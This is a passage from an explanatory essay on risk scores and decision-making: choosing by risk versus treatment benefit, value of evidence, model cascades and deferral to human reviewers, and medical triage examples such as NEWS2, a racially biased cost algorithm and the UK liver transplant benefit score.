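| Trial | People or households analysed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
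| Large grants to very poor households in India | 796 | Household spending |
| Job training in the United States | 722 | Income |
| Small kindergarten classes in Tennessee | 3,712 | Test scores |
| Licorice gargle before surgery | 236 | Throat pain |
| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | 401 | Headache severity |

For each trial, they predicted the outcome without treatment and counted people with worse predictions as higher risk. They then estimated treatment effects with a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the outcomes with the probability of being treated. Suppose the model predicts that a woman will earn 10 if she gets the training, she had a one-in-two chance of getting it, and she got it and earned 14. The estimator divides the model's error, 4, by the probability, 0.5, and adds the result to the prediction, so her "pseudo-outcome" with training is 18. For a similar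 woman who didn't get the training, it is just the prediction, 10. The average over many such women is 14, so the method corrects the model's error. The estimator is right on average if either the model or the probability is right, but the value for any one person is very noisy.

In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average. The exception was job training, where the benefit was about the same at every level of risk. But the confidence intervals were wide in all five trials, and much of the variation in estimated effects was unrelated to risk. Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the difference was never statistically clear.

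When the model had to predict effects from the information available about each person, choosing people by predicted benefit was clearly better than ranking them by risk in only one of the five trials, the kindergarten trial, which was by far the largest. There was weaker evidence of an advantage in the job training trial and none in the other three.

To find out what better predictions could achieve, Sharma and Wilder gave their model partial information about the outcomes in advance. It ranked people by their pseudo-outcomes, which nobody could know before deciding whom to treat. With this information, choosing people by benefit was significantly better than choosing them by risk in every trial. Better data may therefore help a lot, but this result probably overstates how much. The pseudo-outcomes seem to have been used both to choose people and to measure their benefit, so someone who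 did well after treatment through luck, which no amount of data could predict, would count as a good choice.

Sharma and Wilder also imitated data from ordinary records, rather than a trial, by deleting up to 40% of the data in a biased way, for example by removing the treated people who had benefited most. When the aim was the highest total benefit, choosing people by the biased estimates of benefit was still at least as good as choosing by risk in all five trials, given the simulated accurate estimates. They conclude that the main obstacle is a shortage of large, detailed datasets, more than bias in the data. This conclusion rests on the simulated estimates, so it assumes that such datasets would make effects predictable.

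### Why risk is easier to learn

The two groups of stroke patients show why researchers so often cannot tell from real data who benefits. Suppose a researcher has records of 400 untreated patients from each group. The baseline risks are 40% and 20%, a difference of 20 percentage points, and the standard error of the estimated difference is about 3 points, so the researcher will almost certainly rank the groups correctly by baseline risk.

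Now suppose that half of the patients in each group receive the treatment. The two effects, 2 and 10 points, differ by 8 points. To estimate that difference, the researcher must combine four stroke rates, each from only 200 patients. The standard error is about 6 points, so in roughly one study in eleven, the group that benefits less would seem to benefit more. With dozens of smaller groups, many would be ranked in the wrong order.

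A score for the wrong quantity can therefore lead to better decisions than a poor estimate of the right one. This trade-off applies to all scores, not just those for treatments. As a compromise, Rekkas and colleagues propose predicting benefit from baseline risk alone. They tested several such models in 648 simulated scenarios. With 4,250 patients, a model that lets the relative effect rise or fall steadily with risk was best in most scenarios. More flexible models did better only when the true relationship was strongly curved, and mainly with 17,000 patients. A model that assumes a constant relative effect was best only when the true effect was constant.

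Most of these scenarios assumed that benefit depends on baseline risk, which favours models of this kind. In a few scenarios where other characteristics also changed the effect, all the models made larger errors, although their ranking stayed the same. Even in GUSTO-I, with over 30,000 patients, the predictions scored only 0.525 on a measure of how well they separated patients who benefited more from those who benefited less, where guessing would score 0.5. A doctor could trust the general trend from such a model, but not rely on it to identify which individual patients would benefit more.

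Good estimates help only if the people making decisions use them. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot study that gave some caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, based on estimated treatment effects. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions.

### Treating the worst-off first

Some people would rank by risk even if they knew every treatment effect. They believe the worst off should come first, and they accept a smaller total benefit as a result. Someone who holds this view and sends help to the people at highest risk is not making a statistical mistake.

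One way to express the view is to give more weight to benefits for people at higher risk. In the stroke example, 100 treatments prevent 2 strokes in the high-risk group or 10 in the other, so treating the high-risk group is right if preventing a stroke there counts more than five times as much. That weight seems large, because a stroke is about as bad for a patient who had a 20% chance of it as for one who had a 40% chance. A large weight is easier to defend when the benefit is money, because a hundred dollars can buy food for a very poor family but make almost no difference to a comfortable one.

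Sharma and Wilder tested how much more weight higher-risk people would need before choosing by risk was better. They increased each person's weight steadily with their position in the risk ranking, and measured the preference as the ratio of the weight at the 75th percentile of risk to the weight at the 25th. At a ratio of 2, choosing by the simulated accurate estimates was still better in all five trials. With 10% of the data deleted in the biased way, the ratio had to reach between about 26 and 70 in four trials before choosing by risk was better. In the kindergarten trial, no ratio up to 100 was enough.

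They also tried Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's outcomes together instead of adding them. Equal percentage gains then count equally, so an extra 10 for a household that spends 100 counts about four times as much as an extra 10 for one that spends 400. The accurate estimates again did better in most cases. The exception was the trial with very poor households, where ranking by risk did better once the bias was severe.

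Sharma and Wilder conclude that only rather extreme preferences would justify ranking by risk when benefits are predictable. This is fair when estimates are accurate and have little bias, but their other results support it less. With 40% of the data deleted, a ratio of about 1.6 was enough to justify ranking by risk in the job training trial, and the trial with poor households needed no extra weight. When the model had only the information actually available, ranking by risk was at least as good for the poor households and for throat pain, even without extra weight for the worst-off. So a moderate preference for the worst-off can reasonably decide the choice when nobody knows much about who benefits.

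Weights can't represent every moral view. City officials who offer housing to the most vulnerable homeless people first may believe that those people have a claim to it, no matter how much others would gain. Sharma and Wilder accept that a direct measure of vulnerability may be more appropriate for people who hold this view. Organ allocation involves a similar conflict between urgency and benefit.

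A hospital that wants to put the worst-off first still needs to know the treatment effects as well as the risks. If the people at highest risk gain nothing from a treatment, giving it to them first leaves them as badly off as before and may expose them to side effects. Inoue recommends identifying groups with high risk and low benefit so that doctors can look for other treatments that would work for them.

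## Deciding whether to gather evidence or ask someone else

A doctor who doesn't know whether a treatment will help can often order a scan, or ask a colleague who has seen more similar cases, before she decides. Both options have drawbacks, and a risk score may be enough to choose between treating and waiting but not to decide whether to investigate further.

### Two alerts with the same score

Suppose a security team gets two alerts, each with a 0.5 chance of being a real attack. Blocking the connection is worth 1 if the attack is real and −1 if it isn't, and ignoring the alert is worth 0. For each alert, blocking and ignoring both have an expected utility of 0.

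The team can also search the affected computer's log, which reduces the value of the outcome by 0.1. For the first alert, the log is empty, so the probability of an attack will stay at 0.5. For the second, the search will change the probability to either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal likelihood. At 0.9, the team would block the connection, which is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At 0.1, it would ignore the alert, which is worth 0. The average is 0.4, or 0.3 after subtracting 0.1 for the search.

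| Alert | Block now | Ignore now | Search the log, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty log | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Informative log | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The team should search the log only for the second alert. If the two kinds of alert were equally common and the team saw only the scores, it would do best to search every log, which would average 0.1. A team that knew which logs were empty would average 0.15, so the abstraction loss is 0.05 per alert.

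A single probability is enough when the utility of an action depends only on the action and the outcome. Searching a log breaks this condition, because its value also depends on what the log contains. The condition would hold again if every log were equally informative. Suppose a search gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the attack is real, and the team blocks the connection whenever the log points to an attack. The expected utility of searching is then

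0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) − 0.1 = p − 0.2.

This is better than ignoring the alert when p is above 0.2. It is also better than blocking at once, which is worth 2p − 1, when p is below 0.8. Pauker and Kassirer use the same kind of calculation to find two cutoffs for a doctor who can order a test. Their rule works if the test is about equally accurate and expensive for every patient. It can fail if a scan is clear for most patients but unreadable for some.

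### The weight of evidence

The two alerts illustrate an old problem in the philosophy of probability. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from its "weight", the amount of evidence the probability rests on. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but in his view it always adds to the weight. He returned to the idea in his *General Theory*. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that he added a footnote there to explain that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

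Suppose someone has tossed one coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and has never tossed a second coin. If she first considered every possible bias equally likely, then after h heads in n tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). That is 0.5 for both coins. If each coin now lands heads four times, her probability rises to 5/6, or about 0.83, for the second coin, but only to about 0.502 for the first.

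Brian Skyrms called this stability resilience in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977). He measured it by subtracting from 1 the largest amount the probability would change if you learned any one statement on a chosen list. If the list contains the possible results of a log search, the alert with the empty log has a resilience of 1, and the other has a resilience of 0.6 because its probability would move by 0.4 either way.

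Resilience also helps with what Karl Popper called the paradox of ideal evidence. A thousand tosses are excellent evidence about a coin, yet they seem irrelevant because they left the probability of heads at 0.5. But they reduced how far the next few tosses could move that probability.

The American philosopher Charles Peirce had raised the same problem in 1878, using a bag of black and white beans. He concluded that a belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. Reporting this second number, or weight, next to each risk score is difficult because there is no agreed way to measure it. Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's “Weight of Arguments”* defines weight as the quantity of relevant evidence, and Keynes himself thought we can compare the weights of two arguments only in a limited range of cases.

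Even a good measure of the weight of evidence doesn't show whether gathering more would help. Suppose the coin with 1,000 recorded tosses has just landed under a cup. The 0.5 probability of heads rests on a great deal of evidence, but lifting the cup would still reveal the result. The probability for the alert with the empty log may rest on hardly any evidence, yet the team can't learn more. *Credal resilience*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, therefore claims only that new information is usually worth more when resilience is low.

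### What evidence is worth

The value of a piece of free evidence is the expected utility of deciding after seeing it, minus the expected utility of deciding now:

value = E[max_a EU(a | result)] − max_a EU(a).

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that the expected value of free evidence is never negative. Ramsey had already proved this and connected it to the weight of evidence in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published sixty years after his death (Ramsey 1990). As with the abstraction loss, the value can't be negative because someone who sees the evidence can always ignore it.

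Evidence has a positive value only if at least one possible result would change the decision. Suppose an alert has a probability of 0.75, and searching its log would change that to either 0.6 or 0.9. The team would block the connection in both cases, so the search has no value, even though the team would learn a lot about the alert. Searching is most useful when some possible results would put the probability far above the cutoff and others would put it far below.

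Good's theorem has conditions that are easy to break in practice. The evidence must be free, and gathering it must not affect the outcome. For example, a team that probes a suspicious computer may warn the intruder. The decision-maker must also use the result well. A doctor who tends to operate on every harmless spot might do better not to order the scan. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the standard view that apparent exceptions to the theorem all involve a hidden cost of learning, but Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, considers the general claim plainly false.

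Good's theorem also assumes precise probabilities. Some philosophers think that someone with little evidence should have a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.7, instead of a single number. A range would be another way to represent low weight. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not hold for people with such ranges under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. These people may prefer to avoid free evidence, which is awkward for anyone who wants to replace each risk score with an interval.

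### Does a full probability model already contain this?

A Bayesian can reply that probability theory is sufficient without a separate idea of weight. A complete model of the second alert includes the probability of an attack, the possible contents of the log and how they are related. This is enough to calculate the value of a search. The philosopher James Joyce argued along these lines in 2005. On his account, weight appears in how a person's probabilities are spread over the possible chances of an event, and in how firmly they hold when new data come in. For the coin with 1,000 tosses, nearly all the probability is on biases close to one half, while for the new coin it is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

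I think this reply is right about the theory.

It defends probability theory, but not reporting only one number. The two coins have the same probability of heads, and the two alerts have the same score, so someone who receives only that number can't recover the rest of the model. The team doesn't need the whole model, because two numbers are enough to choose among three actions: how much better blocking is than ignoring, and how much better searching is. These are 0 and −0.1 for the first alert, and 0 and 0.3 for the second.

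### Passing a case to another judge

Asking someone else raises the same difficulty, because the value of asking depends on what the other person knows. The oldest rule for it avoids the difficulty by assumption. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a program that recognises patterns should decline to answer. Let a mistake cost 1 and declining cost c, and let η₁ be the probability that the program's best answer is right, which is its confidence if it is well calibrated. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − η₁, so the program should decline when 1 − η₁ > c, or

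η₁ < 1 − c.

If the penalty for declining is 0.1, the program should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.9. A cutoff on confidence is optimal here because the penalty for declining is the same in every case, so only confidence varies. The same is true if the program passes the case to a reviewer who is equally accurate on every case. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time and the penalty for using them is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.85.

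Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, let the second judge's accuracy vary. They study cascades of a small model and a larger one. Let η₁(x) and η₂(x) be the probabilities that the first and second judges are right about case x. Keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 − η₁(x), and passing it on has an expected cost of 1 − η₂(x) + c. The first judge should therefore pass it on when

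η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c.

The baseline risk here is the first judge's chance of error, 1 − η₁(x), and the benefit of acting is η₂(x) − η₁(x). If the company has a fixed budget instead of a price, it should send the second judge the cases where this benefit is largest until the budget runs out. With more than two judges, it should use the one with the lowest sum of error probability and cost. Mozannar and Sontag earlier found the two-judge rule for the case where asking is free, in research on "learning to defer", which trains a program to recognise when an expert should take over.

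### When the first judge's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a cutoff on the first judge's true chance of being right is optimal if it puts cases in the same order as the difference between the two judges. For any two cases x and x′,

η₁(x) ≤ η₁(x′) exactly when η₁(x) − η₂(x) ≤ η₁(x′) − η₂(x′).

This condition requires the company to gain more from passing a case on when the first judge is less likely to be right. The second judge can still make mistakes and do worse on some cases than others. For example, if the first judge's accuracy falls from 0.95 on easy cases to 0.5 on hard ones, and the second's falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the gain still rises from 0.04 to 0.4. The condition is stricter than single crossing because it makes a confidence cutoff optimal at every price, not just one.

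The condition fails if the second judge is a specialist. Suppose a general model correctly identifies 60% of dog photos and 40% of bird photos, while a dog specialist identifies 90% of the dogs and 5% of the birds. A rule based on the first model's confidence would send the bird photos to the specialist first and lose 35 percentage points of accuracy on them. Jitkrittum and colleagues built a similar cascade with ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, 119 of them dogs. They trained the second model on all the dog photos and a varying share of the others. Taking the second model's confidence into account helped very little when they included all the other photos, but it helped significantly when they included only 4% or 2% of them.

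Noisy labels cause a different kind of waste. If the recorded answers for some cases are close to random, neither judge can predict them, so a second opinion doesn't help. But the first judge has low confidence in these cases, so a confidence rule passes them on. To test this, the researchers gave random training labels to 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in a set of small images. The confidence rule was less accurate than rules that learned not to pass such images on. They found the same in a more realistic dataset where 60% of the labels were wrong.

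The last failure occurs when the training data differ from the cases the models are later used on. In the experiment, some of the 100 classes had 500 training images each and the rest had 50, while the test set contained all classes equally. The larger model did better on the rare classes. When 50 or 75 of the classes were rare, a rule that learned to pass images from these classes to the larger model did clearly better than the confidence rule.

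A real cascade can't use the second model's confidence to decide whether to run it, because getting that confidence requires the computation the cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a very small network to predict, from the first model's output, the gain from running the second. The network's inputs included the ten highest probabilities and the predicted class, which together contain more information than a single confidence score. It could learn, for example, that photos the first model labelled "terrier" were worth passing on.

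The learned rules are no better than a confidence cutoff when the second model's mistakes are unpredictable. One of the rules also fitted its training data closely but failed on new photos when the specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog images. All the experiments used images, and the researchers don't claim their list of failures is complete.

### Later work on routing

The rule has needed little revision since 2023. Later researchers have mainly looked for better ways to estimate the gain, or for guarantees that hold when the estimates are poor.

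Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, took the first approach with language models. Their cascade paired a 13-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one. They trained a third model, with 86 million parameters, to predict from a question how confident the largest model would be. A simple classifier then combined this prediction with signals from inside the 13-billion-parameter model to estimate the chance that this model was wrong and the largest was right.

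They compared this with a plain confidence cutoff that passed 40% of questions on. On five sets of test questions, their method reached the same accuracy while passing on 15% to 34%, which reduced total computation by 10% to 42.5%. The largest reduction was on a set of yes-or-no questions. However, a version without the 86-million-parameter model did slightly better on that set, so most of that reduction probably came from a better estimate of the first model's confidence. The cascade used models from 2023, and the reductions could be quite different with current ones.

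Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) accept in *LEC* that uncertainty scores can't fully separate right answers from wrong ones. They still use a cutoff for each of two models, but choose the cutoffs together. If the first model is too uncertain, the question goes to the second, and if that is also too uncertain, the system gives no answer. The aim is to keep the share of wrong answers among the answers it gives below a chosen limit α.

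To find the cutoffs, they use questions with known answers. If a pair of cutoffs would accept k answers, e of them wrong, the pair is allowed only if

e − αk ≤ −1.

With a limit of 10% and 100 accepted answers, at most nine can be wrong. The method uses the allowed pair that accepts the most answers. On one set of trivia questions, it accepted 9% more correct answers than methods based on confidence intervals.

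The guarantee is useful to a company that has promised a certain error rate, but the scores still aren't enough for routing, because the method doesn't account for the cost of running the second model or how much that model improves each answer. The guarantee also holds only on average and assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to set the cutoffs. De Pastor's router for simulated robots is closer to the 2023 rule, since it predicts the benefit of escalating each task.

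### Reviewers with a backlog

All these rules treat the burden of asking as fixed. That is reasonable for a company that pays per question to use a larger model, but not for a hospital with three radiologists, where every extra scan delays the ones behind it.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that can handle each task automatically or send it to a team of human reviewers. Each task has a risk score s. Sending it to the team costs a fixed fee plus the delay it causes to other tasks. They call this second cost the shadow price of capacity, and define it as the increase in all expected future costs when the queue grows by one task. The best rule is to send a task to a person when

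expected cost of automating ≥ fee + shadow price.

In the simulation, automating a task with a risk score of s has an expected cost of 50s², and the fee for human review is 2. The cutoff for sending a task to a person is a score of 0.2 when the shadow price of reviewers' time is zero, and 0.4 when it is 6. A task with a score of 0.3 should therefore go to a person when the reviewers have little to do, but not when they are busy.

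The backlog is the same for every task that arrives at a given moment, so it moves the cutoff without changing the order of the tasks. A threshold on the risk score is therefore still optimal at each queue length. But this result depends on Wang and Rachev's assumption that reviewers never make mistakes, which is Chow's assumption in another form. If reviewers were no better than the AI at some of the riskiest tasks, sending those tasks first would waste the reviewers' time.

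The model also includes drift, periods when the AI becomes less reliable without its scores changing. In the simulation, drift doubles the cost of automating a task to 100s². At a shadow price of 6, the cutoff then falls from 0.4 to about 0.28. Drift can also lengthen the queue and raise the shadow price, which pushes the cutoff back up. Wang and Rachev therefore assume that the added risk outweighs the added congestion when they prove that the cutoff falls.

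No cutoff can make up for too few reviewers. In the simulation, ten tasks arrive each minute, and each of the five reviewers can handle 1.2 per minute, for a total of six. (The paper gives the total as 7.5, which seems to be an error.) If safety rules required a person to check more than 60% of tasks, the queue would grow without limit. The company would have to hire more reviewers or accept fewer tasks.

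Wang and Rachev report an average cost of 58.37 with a fixed cutoff, 27.00 with one that adjusts for the backlog, and 26.05 with one that also adjusts for drift. Nearly all of the reported saving comes from adjusting for the backlog. But the fixed cutoff was poorly chosen. On average, only 0.22 tasks were waiting or under review, so the five reviewers had almost nothing to do. The standard formula for such a queue implies that a fixed cutoff of 0.3 would cost about 23 per minute: 12.5 for mistakes, 8.4 in fees and 2.2 for delays. That is lower than the figure for the supposedly optimal policy, so the simulation is not good evidence of how much a moving cutoff saves. The case for raising the cutoff as the queue grows rests on the theory, which builds on research since the 1960s on when a busy service should turn customers away.

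## Triage scores in medicine

A nurse on a busy ward can't order a scan or call a specialist for every patient, so hospitals use scores to decide who gets attention first. Researchers have shown what a few of these scores leave out, and sometimes what happened when someone changed them.

### Adding up vital signs

The National Health Service (NHS) introduced the National Early Warning Score in 2012 to help staff notice patients who are getting worse, and revised it in 2017 as NEWS2. According to *Utilisation of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, it covers six signs: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each sign gets from 0 points (normal) to 3 (far from normal), and patients on extra oxygen get 2 more. According to *Exploring the impact of age on the predictive power*, a total of 5 or more indicates a medium risk of a serious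 event, and 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team trained in critical care.

As with the converted body temperatures in the earlier example, a single cutoff on the points catches both very low and very high readings, but clinicians cannot tell from the total what kind of help the patient needs.

The total also hides how the points are spread across the signs. A patient with a pulse of 95, a temperature of 38.5 °C and an oxygen saturation of 95% scores 1 point for each, for a total of 3. A patient with a systolic blood pressure of 85 and no other abnormal sign also has a total of 3. The first may have a mild infection, while the second may be bleeding internally. NEWS2 therefore routes patients by both the total and the highest score for any one sign. A score of 3 for one sign prompts an urgent review, whatever the total.

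Reviewing every patient with a 3 may still not be worthwhile. Suppose the trigger leads to 100 more reviews and finds two patients who need urgent help. By the usual formula, the trigger is worthwhile only if finding one such patient matters more than 49 times as much as avoiding an unnecessary review. Some patients with chronic respiratory failure would set off the trigger constantly because their usual oxygen saturation is low, so NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for them.

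The evidence on the extra trigger is indirect. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* compared NEWS2 with a system triggered by individual signs in 1,586 emergency patients from the two most urgent triage categories. Patients who triggered the single-sign system had about 1.7 times the odds of dying and 3.3 times the odds of needing critical care in the emergency department. These associations were stronger than those for any NEWS2 cutoff, although a NEWS2 score above 4 had the strongest association with admission to intensive care. Neither system predicted any of these outcomes well, with every AUROC below 0.7. A single extreme sign therefore contains useful information, but the study tested single signs as an alternative to the total score, rather than in addition to it as NEWS2 uses them.

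*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* found that staff on a respiratory unit were more likely to call for medical help when one vital sign was extreme than when several were mildly abnormal. About 15% of the patients they called about had a score below 5. Of the patients they called about at least once, 24.4% died in hospital, compared with 7.3% of the others. The odds of death were still four times as high after the researchers adjusted for each patient's average score. The staff may have noticed dangers that the total score leaves out, though an average over a whole stay can also hide a single day of very high scores.

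On the same unit, 93.5% of scores of 5 or more did not directly lead to an escalation, perhaps partly because doctors already knew about these patients. Staff on such a unit could easily ignore extra alerts. Neither study measured how many patients the extra trigger helps or how many needless reviews it causes, so the case for it rests mainly on examples like the patient with low blood pressure.

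The total is still a good score by the standards of its field. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* found that the original NEWS ranked patients with suspected infection better than scores designed specifically for infection did.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

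The algorithm calculated a risk score from a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted medical costs, and hospitals and doctors spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to have the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination.

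The score was well calibrated for its proxy, cost. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, actual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

To find out how much the choice of label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different outcomes, again without using race. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

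| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the group nearly doubled between the first model and the last, although all three models look reasonable on the first two measures. A hospital that compared only their accuracy might have chosen any of them.

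In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. That is much higher than 26.7%, probably because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real algorithm has to predict.

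The doctors who reviewed the referrals corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with the same score would have made it 18.3%, and selecting those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have made it 26.9%. Human review doesn't necessarily restore what a score leaves out, even when the reviewers have information from each patient's records.

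The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the same inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop a better version together.

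Since then, checking the label has become part of the advice to developers. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a check of whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* reviewed 58 studies. Of these, 41 dealt only with ways to reduce disparities, 14 dealt only with whether algorithms affect disparities, and three dealt with both. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines an algorithm as unbiased if patients who receive the same score have the same basic needs.

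The cost algorithm failed that standard, but even a score that met it would measure patients' needs rather than how much they would benefit from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

### A correct prediction under the wrong care

A score can also mislead when its label is the outcome that matters. A well-known example is a pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed in 2015. Hospitals hoped to use such models to decide which patients they could safely treat at home. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to develop complications, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

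Narayanan, Wang and colleagues retell the case in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* They explain that the pattern in the data was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they got better treatment and did well.

The model had learned the risk of patients with asthma under intensive care, E[Y(1) | asthma]. Whether to send them home depends on their risk without intensive care, E[Y(0) | asthma]. Suppose 5% of them die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 10% of other patients die with ordinary hospital care. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends home the patients with asthma and keeps the others. Of every 100 patients with asthma, 25 would then die instead of 5.

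The 5% prediction is correct as long as care stays the same. A hospital could safely use it to estimate how many deaths to expect next winter, but not to decide whether to withdraw treatment, because the prediction assumes that patients receive that treatment.

Retraining the model would not solve this. With the invented figures, the new records would show a 25% risk, so the next version would send patients with asthma back to intensive care. Their risk would fall to 5% again, and the version after that would send them home. Deleting asthma from the inputs wouldn't help either, because the model could still identify these patients by their prescriptions, and the mistake would be harder to see. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, collecting more records would not help, because none would cover a patient with asthma who had gone without it. The hospital would have to rely on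 medical knowledge or on data from places that treat these patients differently.

In the real case, researchers spotted the pattern before anyone used the model. Narayanan and colleagues note that the example is now a standard argument for models whose coefficients people can read and check. Readable coefficients help people catch a mistake this obvious, but they didn't prevent a similar absurdity in the British system for allocating livers.

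### Urgency and benefit in liver transplants

Most countries with a shortage of donor livers offer them to the sickest patients first. They measure urgency with MELD (the Model for End-stage Liver Disease), which *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes as a basic algorithm for predicting survival on the waiting list. The original version combined three blood measurements: bilirubin, creatinine and how quickly the blood clots.

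Some patients need a transplant even though their blood results are fairly good. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* lists cancer, cholangitis (an inflammation of the bile ducts) and metabolic disorders as examples. In the United States, these patients' doctors can ask a national board for an exception. According to UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*, the board considers patients whose score does not accurately reflect their medical urgency, and doctors can appeal a refusal.

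Most exception scores depend on the median MELD score at transplant for the donor hospital, which HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) revised for every donor hospital. An exception score therefore uses the MELD scale to give the patient a place in the queue, not to make a prediction about the patient. This helps patients whom the formula overlooks, but *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* points out that patients with liver cancer can have the same priority despite very different chances of survival, both with and without a transplant.

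Ranking by urgency has a second drawback, which exceptions don't address. The sickest patient may be too ill to live long after the operation, and *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns of futile transplants if there is no limit on how ill a recipient can be.

The United Kingdom tried to solve this by ranking liver transplant candidates by treatment effect. Researchers first simulated allocation by need, by the expected result of the transplant and by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. On 20 March 2018, the health service began to use a transplant benefit score for livers donated after brain-stem death. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that the score applies to adults on the elective list, after livers have been offered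 to super-urgent patients and a few other groups.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines transplant benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular donated liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. This difference is in principle what a hospital should want to know, but the score counts survival only over the next five years.

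Two invented patients show what this limit does:

| | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, without a transplant | 1 | 2.5 |
| Years lived in the next five, with one | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **3.5** | **2** |
| Total years lived, without a transplant | 1 | 3 |
| Total years lived, with one | 12 | 35 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **11** | **32** |

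The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years. The limit affects most patients, because 83% of adults who have an elective transplant are alive five years later, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*.

The limit also undermines the purpose of the benefit score, because it makes the score mostly a measure of urgency, as the system it replaced was. Narayanan and colleagues point out that nearly every group of patients is expected to survive about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so the differences between scores come almost entirely from expected survival without a transplant.

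A patient group warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The problem became widely known in 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on a 31-year-old woman who had discovered by accident that the score would decide her place in the queue. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) quotes a finding that some older patients who are not ill enough to join the waiting list have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients whose condition is most urgent.

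The website agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than those over 60. That figure alone is weak evidence of unfairness, since a system based on urgency would also make patients wait longer if they could survive longer without a transplant. The comparison of scores is stronger evidence because it involves younger patients who are already very ill.

The score had a separate fault for patients with cancer. It used one set of models for them and another for everyone else, and it predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. In the score's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through it. The models were readable, but each set's coefficients looked normal on their own, and researchers saw the absurd result only when they put the same patient through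 both sets.

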